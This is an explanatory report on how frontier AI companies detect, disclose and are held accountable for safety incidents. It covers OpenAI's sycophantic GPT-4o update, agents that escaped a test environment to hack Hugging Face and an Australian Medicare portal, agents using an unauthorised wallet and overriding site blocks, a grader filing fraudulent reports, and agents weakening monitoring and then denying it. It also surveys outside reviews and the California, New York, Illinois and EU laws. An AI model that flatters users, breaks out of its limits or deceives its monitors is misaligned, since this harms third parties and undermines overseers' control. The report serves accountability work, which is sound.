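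The simplest method is to rerun old tests on each update and compare the results with the previous version's. The tests need to be large. Suppose an update doubles the share of harmful answers from 1% to 2%. On 200 questions, testers would expect four harmful answers instead of two, a difference that could easily happen by chance. On 10,000 questions, they would expect 200 instead of 100, and the change would be obvious.

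Rerunning tests finds only faults that someone has already written a test for. A company can look for others by giving an update to a small share of users first. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including it. Among users who have a million conversations a day, the fault should appear about ten times a day. If someone notices it, the company can go back to the previous version before most users are affected.

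Users are often the first to notice a problem. OpenAI lists support tickets, reporting forms, its own employees, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of an incident.

For agents, OpenAI also offers automatic checks on actions such as sending sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a separate system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The agent keeps working during the review, so it may finish a deletion before the system reacts. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and tells developers to keep requiring human approval for important actions.

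Real conversations can reveal faults that nobody predicted. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, then to judge whether the chatbot caused it. Software groups the results into common themes. The search excludes conversations from users who opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

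Conversations in which the mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain problems under OpenAI's Model Spec. But if one ordinary conversation in 1,000 had a problem, reviewers would still have to read about 500 of these conversations to find one with a problem. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* also describes LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth checking.

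A search for unhappy users will also tend to miss faults that users enjoy, and OpenAI's best-known withdrawal involved a fault of this kind.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

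*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical essay, attributes the fault to training on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that please them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to please them at the expense of the truth. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in May 2025, saying that the ratings had weakened the training signal that had been limiting flattery.

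The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial could not make up for the missing test, because people who enjoy flattery are likely to say they prefer the new version.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was an expert's impression rather than a score. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early. The promise about experts' impressions was probably the most useful, because it would have applied to this update and could also catch faults that have no test yet.

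The withdrawal may not have solved the whole problem. The essay argues that even the restored model appears to have contributed to delusions and suicides among users. Its author wrote it angrily in an afternoon, so it is weak evidence for such a serious claim. But restoring the earlier version could remove only what the update had added, so any flattery already in GPT-4o would have remained.

OpenAI's safety framework was little help here. Flattery fell outside its list of severe dangers, so the framework didn't require a test for it.

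### What an incident plan requires

When something goes wrong, a company has to detect the problem, contain it, investigate, tell the people affected, publish an account and fix the cause. These steps overlap. If a company waits until its investigation is finished to warn people, they can't protect themselves in the meantime.

OpenAI described its plan for handling incidents in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, shortly before its most serious known incidents. Under the plan, staff assess how severe a possible incident is, alert the right teams, contain the damage and look for the root cause. They then work out whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is "advisable". The published description gives no deadline for telling victims, beyond any set by law, and doesn't specify what behaviour should make staff stop a test.

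Anthropic's framework covers incidents in less detail. If the company's protections change from those described in its last risk report, it must track the change and will generally disclose it in a later report, which could be months away. If an employee reports a breach of the framework and Anthropic confirms both the breach and a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board. It can choose whether to tell the public.

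### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. Agents running on the models escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. One model, Sol, was already in use by customers, but the test ran it without its usual safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

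The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day by another route.

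Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm that led to the discovery three days later, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face that the two events were probably connected, and it told the public on 21 July.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes growing calls for a fuller account after OpenAI's first statement. OpenAI added details on 28 and 29 July and published a technical report on 26 August. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model.

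OpenAI had an incident plan throughout, but the people who saw the early signs didn't treat them as an emergency, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand their significance. OpenAI is now adding rules for when staff must report behaviour such as trying to get around a barrier or coordinating between separate tests. It is also clarifying who can pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. These changes are sensible because they directly address the decision made on 27 June.

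OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for solving tasks by unintended methods, which can teach them to use such methods again. Better containment will not remove this underlying cause. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the breach that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

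Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past training and testing. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. It confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

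OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after identifying the breach to tell the agency, while Hugging Face waited one day. The EU's code of practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
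| Main breach | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identified it | 19 to 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from the start of the breach to telling the victim | 9 | 83 |

The circumstances partly explain the difference. Hugging Face had already announced that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI's agents were still active when staff found them. In the Medicare case, staff were reviewing records of an event that had ended weeks earlier. But the portal still had the weakness, and anyone else who found it could have used it while OpenAI waited.

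ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. He was right, although his own government also lost several days. It's hard to show that the delay broke OpenAI's published plan, which let the company decide on any outreach the law didn't require.

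### The other cases

OpenAI began publishing smaller cases after outsiders exposed one. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the posts, and it promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

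*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 cases, most from May or June. OpenAI had discovered or disclosed most of those only months later.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of the cases. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they were acting ethically, then went ahead. OpenAI didn't discover the 26 June payment until September.

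In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. In another case, from 6 October, a grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. OpenAI has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations.

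Monitoring can also fail. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have pursued their tasks too persistently, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The published cases are probably a small part of the total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from 26 September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. Many of these may turn out to be trivial. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so readers can't tell from a rise or fall in the number on its page whether its models are behaving better.

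## Who checks that a company follows its own framework?

A company's own staff do most of the checking. Outside reviewers do more than they used to, but they see only what the company agrees to show them. Of the three main frameworks, Anthropic's has the most detailed rules for both internal and outside checks.

### Checks inside the company

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of compliance. The officer approves releases, makes sure that compliance work gets enough resources, checks major contracts against the policy, interprets unclear passages and receives reports of violations. These duties can conflict, because an employee who thinks a release broke the rules might have to complain to the person who approved it and interpreted the rules.

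Anthropic partly addresses this problem by letting staff choose who receives their reports, and at least one of the choices is an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. Staff can report anonymously, and if a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The framework has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, who decides on releases with the officer.

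In February 2026 Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally about a possible violation. That should help, because a phrase such as "significant effort" is so vague that an employee may not know whether anyone has broken the rule.

Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation if they report violations. It also limits its use of non-disparagement agreements, in which someone promises not to criticise the company. These agreements can't stop employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and can't require them to keep the agreement secret. But former employees normally still have to protect confidential information, so they may be free to say that a safeguard is weak but not to show why.

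OpenAI's framework also lets employees report possible violations, which the company promises to investigate. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a dismissal was retaliation, because the company can usually give another reason and the employee may not be free to answer.

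### Correct steps and correct conclusions

Anthropic's yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. In 2024, for example, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late. A procedural review would easily catch this, but the delay probably did little harm, and Anthropic says its staff used the time to improve the tests.

The 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters was far more serious, but a procedural review could easily have missed it.

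Procedural checks are still worth having because they take little effort, two reviewers will usually reach the same answer, and a company that skips steps when it is busy may be careless elsewhere too. But a company can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule, as Anthropic did when it doubled the interval between tests.

Checking a conclusion is much harder because the reviewer needs the evidence behind it, enough expertise to see what is missing, and the freedom to disagree in public.

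### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise, its framework requires a full outside review only if a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that the public version omits too much.

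Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their managers also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board, and can redact only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence and reasoning, explain where they disagree, and judge whether the public version leaves out anything that matters to those disagreements. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about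 how Anthropic handled the review.

Some actual reviews have had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning much better than its facts.

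METR also relied heavily on Anthropic's own information when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee (METR, 2026). METR had ten working days to run a few tests itself. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

For the November reviews of automated research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. METR used this right to tell readers that most of its best evidence had been redacted. Without that disclosure, readers would not have known why the support for its conclusion looked thin.

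A reviewer can have some influence without being able to block anything. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and the second took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a closer arrangement, announced on 15 October, in which a METR team gets "employee-like access" and publishes its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture helps its own customers adopt Claude, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The framework warns against reviewers whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but this warning wouldn't exclude a large firm with many other clients.

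### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded assessor works inside the company instead of testing a finished model from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every internal use.

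In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and time | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
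| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's, using Goodfire's own tools | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some published findings |
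| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits | — |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and their unedited reasoning | The public, with redactions; a board committee, in full |

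Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly.

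OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

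A lot therefore depends on the committee. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company, points out that nine of the 11 directors of the foundation that controls OpenAI also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who became the committee's chair in 2024, is one of the two who don't, so the committee's leadership is more independent than the overall figure suggests.

Apollo's terms have a different weakness. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had failed for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or records of the failure. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a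 finding is unfavourable.

If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. This could easily discourage someone from reporting a problem. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

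OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually stop assessors from joining the company for some time after their work ends. Another protocol covers delays before publication. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but much less sense for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

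Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of the September promise, and Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-like". On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding, in which case the absence of bad news wouldn't amount to a good result.

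### Testing by government institutes

The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't need the companies' money, and they can call on government security experts. But they need companies to give them models before release. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates, and it named both institutes among the testers it had worked with. It also said that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company often decides what the public learns first.

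AISI also publishes some work itself, including its December 2026 cyber test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how it tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. AISI said in 2024 that it would publish only selected results and would leave out proprietary, sensitive or national security information, so the absence of published results for a model is not evidence that the model did well. These institutes mainly test models and safeguards, so they might find a dangerous ability without checking whether the company followed its own procedures.

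### Grading the companies

Graders can work from public documents, so a company can't stop them by refusing access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on how well they identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and assign responsibility for them, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even the highest-scoring company could have reached 52% by adopting the best practices from the other frameworks.

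In the Future of Life Institute's index, experts assess companies' frameworks as well as current harms, governance, disclosures and plans for controlling much more capable AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got an overall C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The summer 2026 edition found fuller frameworks but still criticised their "weak teeth".

A company can also score well for its promises and then fail to keep them. *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises a study of whether 16 companies kept voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. These commitments were separate from the companies' safety frameworks.

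| What the study graded | Average score | Companies that scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| All commitments | 53% | None |
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 |
| Red-teaming | 62% | 3 of 16 |
| Letting outsiders report problems | 34.4% | 8 of 16 |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 of 16 |

The study relied on public evidence, so its score for weight security is hard to interpret. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would get the same zero as one that leaves them exposed.

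Google DeepMind raised a similar objection in July 2025, saying that outside gradings did not account for all its safety work. Companies also defend flexible wording, which tends to score badly. Microsoft prefers descriptions to numbers, and Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid. These objections have some merit, since a precise rule can still be a bad one. But a company that wants credit for work the graders can't see could publish more of it, or let an outside reviewer confirm it.

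### Reviewers who depend on the company

The main worry about outside reviewers is that a company can stop inviting those who criticise it. Payment can add to the pressure on reviewers to be lenient. OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers, though it says no payment depends on the result. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 and Transluce's pilot are unpaid, which removes one reason to be lenient, but unpaid evaluators still need access and may worry that a company won't invite them back after a harsh report.

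The assessors' right to describe refusals and redactions is probably the most useful safeguard, because it lets readers see interference even when the evidence has to stay secret. It helps less when a company sets limits at the start. If a company never lets assessors study a certain model, they may not know enough to tell readers what they missed.

Reviewing several companies together could make reviewers less dependent on any one of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR still needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public facts. But it designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, and a company that dropped out after a critical report would have to explain why it left when its rivals had stayed.

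## What does the law require of a framework?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It allows the state to fine a developer that breaks its own framework, which outside reviewers can criticise but not fine.

California's legislature took the idea of safety frameworks from the companies. It noted in *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough to protect the public. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before signing this one.

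### What California requires

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it's unclear what the state could do if a smaller one ignored these duties.

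A framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

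The definition leaves out information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore can't use this exception just because a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous advice. This rule is stricter than the companies' own clauses on marginal risk.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
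- setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and testing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before a release or extensive internal use
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- finding and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff follow these procedures
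- managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight

This list is close to what the leading companies' frameworks already contained. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company could probably comply with a vague paragraph on each.

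A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It can therefore weaken a rule up to 30 days before disclosing and explaining the change. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter because the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how much outsiders were involved in them. It can do this in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must give its reasons and keep the full text for five years.

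### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

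These protections cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The act leaves California's older whistleblower law in place for everyone else, so "illusion" is too strong. Still, an engineer on an unrelated team who happened to find a problem would not get the new protections.

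The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. One fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework. A company with many violations could pay more, but for the biggest developers the publicity would probably do more harm than the fine.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law

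Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

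Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mission Local, a senior official at the emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

The clause on deception might apply. It excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking. Someone would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI rather than simply finding a way out, and that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI, which analysed the breach under the California, New York and Illinois laws, found the answer "far from clear".

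Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have accepted the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI opposed SB 53 but now wants it strengthened. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI's proposed definition of these incidents covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

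That would be an improvement. It would cover Hugging Face, where agents took private code, and probably the Australian Medicare portal, but probably not the thousands of posts that agents left on a German wiki.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act copies most of SB 53, but it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened.

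New York's law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to carry it out. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, and share the office's costs. The regulator can write further rules, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that these may require companies to report or publish more. This rulemaking power is probably the most important difference from California, because New York could respond to a vague framework without passing a new law. Unlike SB 53, the act has no section protecting whistleblowers.

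*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require a yearly independent audit. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required audits, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and so did New York's original bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports.

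Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of the published documents. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

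The audit should make it harder for a company to break its own rules for months without anyone outside finding out, though the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. The rules on registration and whistleblowers start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm DWT. DWT argues that the three similar state laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states.

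### The European code

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

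The code's Safety and Security chapter specifies what a framework must contain in more detail than the American laws do. It names four risks that every signer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signers must define measurable levels of risk, justify which they would accept and describe the protections needed at each level. They must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk level their models have reached so far, which none of the three state laws requires.

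Signers must give the framework to the Commission's AI Office within five working days of confirming it, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if that helps manage the risks. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. A serious cybersecurity breach counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach looks much closer to the European definition than to California's.

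Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. It did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models.

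| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits, January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement, August 2026 |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Outside checks | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models under the code, with exceptions |
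| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Why companies publish two documents

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. One reason for the additional frameworks is that the laws cover risks the voluntary documents leave out. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but SB 53 covers them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework excludes manipulation, but the European code requires signers to assess it.

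Liability is another likely reason. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its "own frontier AI framework". If Anthropic's legal framework included its promise to delay a model under certain conditions, breaking that promise could lead to a fine. A voluntary policy makes it easier for Anthropic to promise more than the law requires, but the promise is harder to enforce.

The compliance document is the safest guide to what the state can enforce, but the voluntary policy may also have some legal force. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy meets that definition. OpenAI has made this argument easier by calling its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

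The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore be breaking the law. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, so an honest mistake shouldn't lead to a fine.

### The first investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

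The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit blames the breach on this lack of safeguards.

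The state still has to prove these allegations. But a claim that a company misled the public doesn't depend on whether the breach was a critical safety incident, so the narrow reporting rule might not protect OpenAI.

There are no official incident figures yet. California's emergency office must produce its first yearly report by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none so far. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California's report will contain only anonymised totals, and the reports that companies file are exempt from the state's public records law. If the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify, the first total could easily be zero, which would be weak evidence of how safely companies had behaved.

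### Should companies write the rules they must follow?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, argues for California's approach. AI changes so fast that early laws may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own methods, requires them to disclose their evidence and assigns public bodies to check it. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better laws.

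Anthropic's history supports this argument. Its 2023 policy included a rule on models that can copy themselves, and the company relaxed that rule a year later. If California had written the 2023 policy into law, developers might still have to follow the original rule.

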